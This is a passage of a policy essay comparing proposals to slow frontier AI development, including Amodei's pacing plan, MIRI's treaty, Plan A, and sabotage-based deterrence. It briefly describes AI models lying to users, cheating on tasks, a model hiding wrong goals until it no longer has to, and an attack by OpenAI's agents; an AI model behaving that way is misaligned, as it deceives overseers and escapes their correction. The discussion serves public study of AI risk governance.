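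Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse. He argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that this is why nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself, and he observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Sam Altman, by contrast, had just announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

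Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to act on its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, with some costly good decisions and some failures. Parts of the November outline go against the company's interest. Amodei would let states regulate more strictly than Washington in most areas, and companies that complied with the new law could still be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. His case for export controls deserves more suspicion than these proposals, because the policy he defends on safety grounds would also benefit Anthropic commercially. His case could still be correct, but it needs support from people who do not sell AI models.

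### Whether companies can slow down without a law

The September essay won quick support from Amodei's competitors. An hour after it appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Ninety minutes later, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also promised, as Anthropic had, to give evaluators employee-level access, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026). That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days earlier, as Parekh recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026).

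These statements left almost everything undecided. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the companies first need a standard for what counts as paced development. The standard could refer to model capabilities, compute use, or how companies divide resources between running current models and building new ones. They then need a way to check compliance. Finally, the government has to remove legal obstacles and bind any company that refuses to take part, because a single major developer outside the arrangement would leave almost as much risk as before.

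Antitrust law is one of those obstacles. It restricts agreements between competitors, so a joint decision to delay new products could violate it. Amodei wants governments to legally protect safety coordination. Leicht notes that the president might instead be able to use antitrust law to stop such coordination.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves, or an election-season trick. His challenge is fair for the steps a company can take alone, some of which Anthropic has taken, but less fair for a long slowdown, because a company that held back for six months by itself would lose its place to its American competitors.

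Even the voluntary steps are weaker than they look. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly answers this objection because it would write evaluators into law. Until Congress passes something like it, companies can allow inspections and accept short delays, but they have few ways to hold one another to a months-long slowdown.

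### When the lead runs out

If Congress passes such a law and American companies slow down until the lead is nearly gone, Amodei's rule requires the government to let them speed up again unless it has reached an agreement with China. If the safety work is unfinished by then, the companies will be racing with more dangerous systems than those that prompted the slowdown. The plan can therefore postpone the need for an agreement, but it removes that need only if the safety work is finished before the lead runs out.

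Anthropic believes that a long lead would make an agreement easier by giving the United States more influence over AI safety in China and more to bargain with. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept any pacing deal that kept it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten China with "throttling", which it could then give up in exchange for pacing by both sides. His objection applies to a global slowdown that preserves the American lead. In its first response to the September proposals, Beijing dismissed them as fearmongering. Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks China's position may change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

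The slowdown would also weaken the American bargaining position over time. At the start, the United States could offer to hold back systems that China could not expect to build for many months. Near the end, it would have little left to hold back, and China might prefer to wait and catch up. Negotiations and work on verification would therefore have to begin when the slowdown did. In June, Anthropic pledged to help build the systems that a credible pause would require, but it also noted that earlier arms control regimes took decades to develop the infrastructure and trust they needed. Even a 24-month lead would give governments only a fraction of that time to do the same work.

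## A binding agreement is needed whatever the lead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that any American lead would last long enough for the safety work. In two papers from 2025, its Technical Governance Team argued that safe superintelligence may be decades of research away, and that the United States could stop development alone for perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, expects the safety work to take years. Both groups conclude that, even if its lead grows, the United States needs a binding agreement with China, and eventually with every country that could build superintelligence.

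### Why months are not enough

MIRI's case rests on the difficulty of alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that training shapes a model's behaviour automatically, so developers cannot simply write in a goal or read off the goals a model has acquired. Developers have not yet solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from talking models out of their safeguards, or stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. MIRI argues that nobody can rule out alignment taking decades, though it does not claim to know that it will. It adds that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A five-year pause might lower the risk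 substantially, but might also be too short.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, gave more specific reasons in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Luisa Rodriguez spoke to him a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and asked why developers couldn't just fix each failure as it appeared. Kokotajlo answered that the worst failures may stay hidden, because a capable model with the wrong goals might understand its situation and behave well until it no longer had to. He said developers may also have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. He added that a safe system may take longer to build, much as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without.

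Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion AI researchers of human-level ability, thinking a hundred times faster and honestly trying to help. OpenAI's former Superalignment team and Anthropic's Alignment Science team have worked towards handing safety research to AI. MIRI objects that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

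Hidden failures are the strongest of these reasons, because if some failures are hidden, fixing the visible ones is weak evidence of safety. But these reasons, and Kokotajlo's remark that most things take more than three months, are not enough to tell whether the work will take two years or twenty.

Chip export controls would not close a gap of several years either. In the earlier example, the leader is nine months ahead of a rival that a chip shortage holds to three-quarters speed. If dangerous systems were two years away at full speed, the leader could delay them by eight months by slowing to the rival's pace. Stopping at the end until the rival caught up would add another 12 months. The total delay of 20 months would be valuable, but far shorter than MIRI thinks safety may require.

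MIRI also sees no benefit in building superintelligence first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* assumes that whoever builds it soon will probably be unable to control it, so an American superintelligence would be about as deadly as a Chinese one. On that assumption, a lead is useful only for the extra time it provides.

### Three dangerous courses and a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The table below shows its ratings for loss of control, misuse, war and "bad lock-in", meaning that harmful values or a global dictatorship become permanent.

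| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence to gain control over AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
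| Threat of sabotage | Countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI lists seven ways for a national project to fail. China may overtake it, terrorists may get hold of dangerous capabilities, or a rival may start a war to stop it. Progress may stall because the chips or methods are not good enough. The developers may lose control of the AI. Even if they keep control, superintelligence may not give the United States a decisive advantage, for instance because its rivals could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Finally, a few people may use the project to seize power, or the government may find that the steps needed to secure the world are politically impossible. If the project had an 80% chance of avoiding each failure, and the seven were independent, it would have only a 21% chance of avoiding them all. A worldwide halt also needs many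 things to go right, so the same calculation would lower its estimated chance of success too.

The light-touch scenario resembles the world of 2025, when MIRI wrote. It has the advantage of alarming China less than a military project would. But MIRI expects that companies could not by themselves protect their models from foreign states, that competition would make them careless, and that somebody would eventually publish a model able to help terrorists. MIRI doubts that better defences can make up for this, as some advocates hope, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. It also expects governments to step in once private companies can build systems that affect national security.

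MIRI is less certain about mutual threats of sabotage. Such threats might slow AI down without much cooperation, but security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and weak enough for rival governments to monitor the work and interfere. Even if the threats kept the peace, the two governments might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

An "Off Switch" would be the legal, technical and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. In May 2025, MIRI saw too little support for a halt, so it mainly asked governments to build this machinery and keep the option of a halt open. Fourteen months later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the other signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* called for something similar.

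The table favors MIRI's preferred option because its rating for a halt assumes the halt works, while its ratings for the other scenarios are lowered for the ways they could go wrong. MIRI does admit that a halt is difficult to implement, and names its political and technical feasibility as the plan's most important assumptions.

A large enough lead would still be useful, because the United States could pause first and negotiate during the pause. Making that sacrifice would show other governments that it takes the danger seriously. If the lead is small, China has to pause at the same time. MIRI doesn't think a purely American halt could last in either case, because other countries would eventually build the same systems.

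### A treaty against superintelligence

MIRI's November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that other powerful countries could join. The two countries could not maintain a halt alone for long. MIRI estimates that others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so the treaty has to become global. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

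The treaty would ban training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban starts quite low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took about four and five times the 10^24 limit, respectively. People could keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale. MIRI prefers a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

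To enforce the limit, governments would need to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing ones, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their top speed, would take roughly two to four years to complete a banned training run.

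The treaty would also restrict research. MIRI concedes this is normally a bad idea, but argues for it here because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then escape monitoring altogether. A single breakthrough can have the same effect as years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation by a factor of about seven. Governments would forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check, but allow work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

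MIRI thinks the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The ban still looks like the weakest part of the treaty. Unlike a large purchase of chips, a small group's work on a promising idea may leave no records until the group needs a large training run to test it.

Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Members would respond to violations first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then with other means of disrupting the offending project. These other means would presumably include sabotage or force, since MIRI compares them with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

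MIRI admits that such an agreement would have drawbacks. People would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could expose secrets. Governments could also abuse their new powers over chips and researchers, but MIRI considers the present course a greater threat to freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

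The restrictions might end once alignment researchers had years of proven success, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. MIRI accepts that the treaty may not last that long. Leaders could one day have to choose between the risk that someone else is building superintelligence in secret and the risk of building it themselves.

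### Plan A: a deal to go slowly

The AI Futures Project wants a deal with China that slows AI development without ending it. On July 9, 2026, it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

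Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan has four principles. Countries buy time by forbidding an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Companies publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can see what is unsafe and what values the models are learning. Several countries and companies reach the frontier, which prevents any one of them from dominating the rest. Finally, progress is reversible, because the parties destroy the data centres built under the deal if it fails.

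In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies continue to train models there, under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans and use it to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. In the scenario, superintelligence follows around 2040, but the pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved.

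Plan A gives up the American lead that Amodei wants to protect. Open research lets Chinese companies catch up, which is partly why Beijing might accept the plan. China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would gain assurance that China is not racing, but to accept the plan it would have to value that assurance more than its lead.

The AI Futures Project rejected a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, as unstable and hard to win support for. Alexander cites the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A country might also hide the remaining 1.5% of the chips and use them to build dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then.

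Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But Soares doubts it would work as written, because he thinks people using AI systems to do alignment research would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades governments to shut down AI development. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree mainly about whether an indefinite ban or an attempt to solve alignment with AI's help is more likely to fail first.

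The AI Futures Project does not claim that its plan is safe either. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if something like Plan A happens, which is close to Greenblatt's revised estimate for a strong agreement. The project gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

### What happens if the deal collapses

Under Plan A, algorithms improve slowly while the world keeps building chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this makes the deal dangerous to break. Forethought's Tom Davidson has been the main critic on this point. The essay uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

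| The deal collapses in | Compute, compared with 2030 | Speed, compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | A day or less |

The shortest estimates are probably too short, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. But an intelligence explosion that took two months would still leave governments very little time to react. Forethought identifies two further dangers. Researchers would have published algorithms that the deal bans anyone from using, and anyone who broke the deal could adopt them all at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an explosion, so each would have more reason to fear that another was about to start one.

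Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. A country that broke the deal would lose the chips it needed to profit from doing so. The software developer Kyle Corbitt, whom thezvi quotes, did not expect Canadian voters to accept thousands of Chinese data centres in their country, chosen because it would be easy to attack.

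Forethought doubts that the threat would work. The other side would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, before the intelligence explosion finished or the cheat copied its new models elsewhere. It would also have to be willing to do so, which is the harder problem. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return.

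The punishment could hurt China more than the United States. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. If both sides lost their exposed data centres and fell back on chips in storage, China would have only a tenth as much. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these would make up much of the economy. Forethought suggests that AI systems could be programmed to carry out the attack without human approval as the stock of compute grows. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also let machines start what might become a war.

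Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips first and allowing algorithms to improve slowly, because governments could add chips later if necessary but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres worth trillions. However, better algorithms leak easily to secret projects.

The AI Futures Project knew of the problem before publication because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft, and it made compute destruction central to the plan for this reason. It maintains that more compute is a safer source of progress than better algorithms in a deal the parties can reverse. Forethought partly agrees, because large models can reason in readable text, while smaller and more efficient ones might reason in a form that people cannot follow. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, the AI Futures Project called Davidson's criticism constructive. In answering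 Davidson, the project explains why it wants more chips but does not show that a government would sacrifice its own economy to punish a cheat.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little to the danger. If the risk is closer to 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, a deal that collapses could leave everyone worse off. Moderately worried governments should therefore take the objection most seriously, and Plan A would need their support.

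Forethought's other worry is that Plan A would strengthen China. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would enter the race with far more chips and much better algorithms than it has today. Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination, and is sympathetic to it overall.

### What would change their minds

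Better security would barely change this view. If American companies made their models impossible to steal, they would keep their lead until rivals caught up independently, which MIRI expects to take months. Bad security matters more, because a halt becomes much harder once many groups have models that can help build more dangerous ones. Plan A would make the research public anyway, but the plan depends on keeping the most capable models inside their data centres.

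Evidence that export controls could hold China back for many years would matter more. MIRI accepts that a large lead might allow the United States to pause alone at first, so a lead of five or ten years would make an agreement less urgent. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes for, would not be enough if making AI safe takes decades. If a small number of chips were enough to build dangerous AI, or if a country could hide a large number, governments could not enforce the treaty's limits on training, but MIRI would consider the treaty no less necessary.

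Timing affects the two groups similarly. MIRI assumes that catastrophic AI is years or decades away and that AI will go from human-level to superhuman ability in less than ten years. Evidence against either assumption would weaken the case for acting now. thezvi writes that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because they would give up a lot to avoid a distant danger. If dangerous AI arrived earlier, governments would have a stronger reason to make a treaty but less time to negotiate it. MIRI designed its limits to stop development before AI can largely automate AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be much more intrusive.

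Evidence about safety itself is most likely to change their minds. If researchers could show that they had aligned a very capable system, and that the same methods would work on its successors, a few months of safety work might be enough, and a lead could provide that time. Reliable defences against AI-made weapons would also weaken MIRI's case, though they would not solve the problem of control. Without such evidence, someone who thinks safety work will take ten years can accept the most optimistic estimates of security and export controls and still want a treaty.

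By late July, however, Kokotajlo had come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He reasoned that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. His position is now close to Amodei's on the first step, which is to pass a US law without waiting for China. They would disagree if the US lead ran out before China agreed, because Amodei would then let American companies speed up.

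## No far-reaching agreement is needed

The Trump administration accepts neither MIRI's treaty nor Amodei's slowdown, because it thinks AI will decide the contest with China and the United States must therefore keep going. Some policy analysts also see little urgency for an agreement, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think superintelligence is a long way off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes the danger of superintelligence seriously but argues that rival governments can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. These arguments do not form a single case against a far-reaching agreement, because AI cannot both decide the contest with China and be levelling off into an ordinary product.

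### Keep going, because China will

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the bluntest, saying on September 8 that if China were to pull away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). In June he had called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI, above safety and unemployment, as 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *美财长大放厥词* (2026).

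President Trump had dismissed fears of extinction before Amodei's September essay, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The day after the essay, he told reporters in Ireland that he wanted the United States to stay ahead. He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. On September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He attributed the concern about AI to the size of the American lead, and added "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) links this phrase to AI construction, which has supplied a large share of economic growth in his second term.

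House Speaker Mike Johnson applied the argument to Congress. He opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". He would rather the companies took the lead in making AI safer. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, who had dared the companies to slow down by themselves. Sacks wrote that they already have a selfish reason to do so, because they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability encourages care only up to what a company can pay, and the worst outcomes would cost far more.

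Trump thinks the government already has enough power over the companies. In a post reprinted in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026), he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them and said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. The government did temporarily ban one of Anthropic's more advanced models, so it does have some power over individual models. But banning one company's model does not slow the industry, and mostly helps that company's competitors.

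Johnson's warning applies well to a moratorium with no end date, but less well to a slowdown shorter than the American lead, which is all Amodei would have the United States attempt alone. If the country is ahead "by a lot", as Trump says, it can slow down for a while and still be ahead. The administration could answer that nobody can measure the lead precisely, or that a slowdown would be hard to end. In September, though, Trump mainly denied that there was a danger worth slowing down for. If he is right, there is no reason to give up any of the lead for safety, but if he is wrong, the country that wins the race may be the first to lose control of its AI. He and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China. They disagree much more about whether the leading country would itself be in danger.

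The administration also wants American models to spread. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress this in September. Leavy (2026), a supporter of this approach, argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks Amodei's inspections and release tests would prevent American developers from catching up. At the frontier, however, the two ways of winning conflict. If an American company published its best model, China would get the weights too, and the United States would be ahead only in chips and in whatever the company built next.

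Even so, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House later in September on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to Lawder and Freifeld's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By early November he sounded slightly more open. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports this alongside Bessent's account of the new dialogue, which also covers ways of testing models but includes no commitment to slow down.

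The administration's position is consistent. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods are among the least demanding forms of cooperation, and they do not slow the leader down. A country can want both while racing as hard as it can, since an accident or a false alarm would hurt either side. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that in October Bessent criticised "alarmism" about AI and still called for more cooperation with China.

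Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. Anthropic likewise expects a lead to give the United States more to bargain with. But a lead helps in bargaining only if the country that holds it is willing to trade some of it away, and Bessent's reasoning includes no point at which the United States would do so.

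Others doubt that governments could agree on a slowdown even if they wanted one. In an interview for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She may be right that an agreement is unlikely, but that has no bearing on whether the world needs one.

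### If superintelligence is a long way off

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended this decision in February. It considers Sullivan and Feldman's question of whether AI will accelerate to superintelligence or level off. If superintelligence were close and required chips that only the United States had, blocking chip exports might let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage.

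The Brookings commentator thought AI had levelled off instead. Larger models were bringing only modest gains on some benchmarks, users could hardly tell the leading models apart, and future progress would come from useful applications such as coding and legal tools. If so, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to increasingly capable Chinese chips. The commentary does not discuss treaties, but the same reasoning applies to them. A government that expects no superintelligence for a long time has little reason to give up technology, money and secrecy to prevent it.

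The claim of a plateau was wrong. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. Bessent, whose administration had loosened the chip controls, called Mythos a revolutionary step, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Claude's rapid gains in speeding up AI training and the July attack by OpenAI's agents are also evidence against a plateau. Superintelligence may still be far away, and forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely, but nobody can now base a policy on the idea that progress has stalled.

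If there is no plateau, the commentator's own reasoning supports tighter controls, at least if rivals would find superintelligence hard to copy. The commentator assumes they would, but Sullivan and Feldman treat this as a separate question. If superintelligence is both near and easy to copy, they recommend that the United States work with China to stop it from spreading further. The commentator also doubted that the controls were effective, since Chinese companies had built strong models despite them, and this objection applies with or without a plateau.

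Even if AI capabilities had really plateaued, governments would still have needed to negotiate limits on the spread of dangerous models. Models like Mythos can already do serious damage if misused. If the most advanced models had stopped improving, rivals and open-weight developers would have caught up, and many more people would have had the same hacking capabilities. A plateau would have given governments more time to agree on those limits.

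In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) also challenge the urgency, arguing that AI has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but military AI keeps improving, and rivals soon copy each advance. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who have this in mind should say so openly. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins doesn't make clear whether he does.

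Arbel and Tokson also think that racing ahead helps the follower. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Kokotajlo relies on a similar effect when he argues for slowing American companies first. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. These leads depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. Since frontier AI needs chips made with those machines, the American advantage in compute may well outlast any advantage in methods.

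Their argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement, which they recognise as a possible route to a lasting lead. They doubt it because technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and because AI will be limited by hardware and electricity, where China may be better placed. Rivals would then catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. In Gan's scenario, however, the second half of the progress takes only three months. A rival six months behind on the same path would have made less than half the progress when the leader finished. The leader's advantage might still be temporary, but it could be enormous.

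Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race and want the United States to consider common safety standards, measured pacing and international agreements on military AI, which are all harder to discuss when AI development is seen as a race. They also say that building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe would be "collective suicide with extra steps". Their argument therefore supports ordinary regulation and narrow agreements while superintelligence is distant, but if it is near, their position is closer to MIRI's than to Trump's.

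They also warn that talk of a race can start one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. A country that believed its rival was about to acquire a decisive weapon might even attack first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to use this fear to encourage restraint.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their mechanism mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It begins when one government sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence. The rival may dominate the world if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of its AI, so the first government has a reason to stop the project in either case.

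A rival could start with spying and with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. A government that expects this response will not make the bid, or will proceed only as far as its rivals tolerate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the United States and China are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Their strategy combines deterrence with measures to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and with investment in domestic chip production.

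This arrangement is attractive because, unlike a treaty, it does not require governments to trust each other's promises. It might also work where a lead is too short for the safety work, since sabotage is a way to force the rival to stop.

A rough condition shows what the threat depends on. Let p be the chance, in the eyes of the government that is watching, that the rival's project will end in domination or disaster. Let D be the loss it would then suffer, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and C the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when

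s × p × D > C

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 100, C is 10, and sabotage works half the time. The government should then attack once it puts p above 20%. If the rival protects its data centres so well that sabotage works only one time in ten, an attack is not worthwhile even when disaster seems certain, so the threat of attack disappears.

Karl Mueller looks at the same problem from the target's side in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He describes three ways a country can avert an attack on its project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. It can harden or conceal its facilities, which lowers s; threaten to retaliate, which raises C; or reassure its rival,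 for instance through transparency or shared technology, which lowers p and makes peace more attractive.

For Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, these methods have very different effects. Hardening and retaliation protect dangerous projects as well as harmless ones, so they weaken the restraint that the threat of sabotage is supposed to provide. Reassurance prevents an attack by giving the rival less to fear. This is a problem for anyone who wants both deterrence and a protected lead. The better American companies guard their networks against theft, the harder it becomes for China to disrupt a training run quietly, and the sooner it would have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing.

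### What each side must see and hit

The threat works only if a government knows that a rival project exists, where it is, and roughly how far along it is. The government must also distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial training run. Sarah Kreps points out in her essay that the important progress in AI is in datasets, private code and company-owned computing clusters, which are hard for outsiders to assess.

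Some signs are still visible from outside. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. Governments and companies could also publish evaluations of their models. These methods would detect a large new data centre more reliably than a better algorithm running in an old one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add, in the same collection, that civilian and military AI are often the same technology. Inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets to tell the two uses apart.

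The saboteur also needs a target whose loss would matter. While a model is still in training, data centres and their power supplies are obvious targets. Once training is over, the weights can be stored in many places, so an attack on the original data centre no longer removes the model, though it might still deprive the rival of the chips needed to run it on a large scale. Sabotage therefore works best early, which is also when it is hardest to know whether the project is dangerous.

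### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

A missile launch happens at a definite moment, but AI improves a little with every model, so it is hard to say when a rival has gone too far. A government might say it will tolerate AI that assists researchers but not AI that replaces them. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and two governments could easily disagree about whether that crosses the line. A country may cross a vague line by accident, or stop just short of a precise one with everything ready to cross it quickly.

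Kreps regards this kind of uncertainty as the main danger. She compares the period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow misjudged each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes shortening the uncertain period by developing AGI faster, with enough transparency for governments to follow each other's progress. She also hopes AGI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Miles Brundage, who wrote the next essay, thinks speed is what makes the race dangerous, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security.

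Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the uncertain period is already short, and going faster would mainly reduce the time for safety work. Kreps's remedy also requires governments to be open with each other while they race, and she admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that does not.

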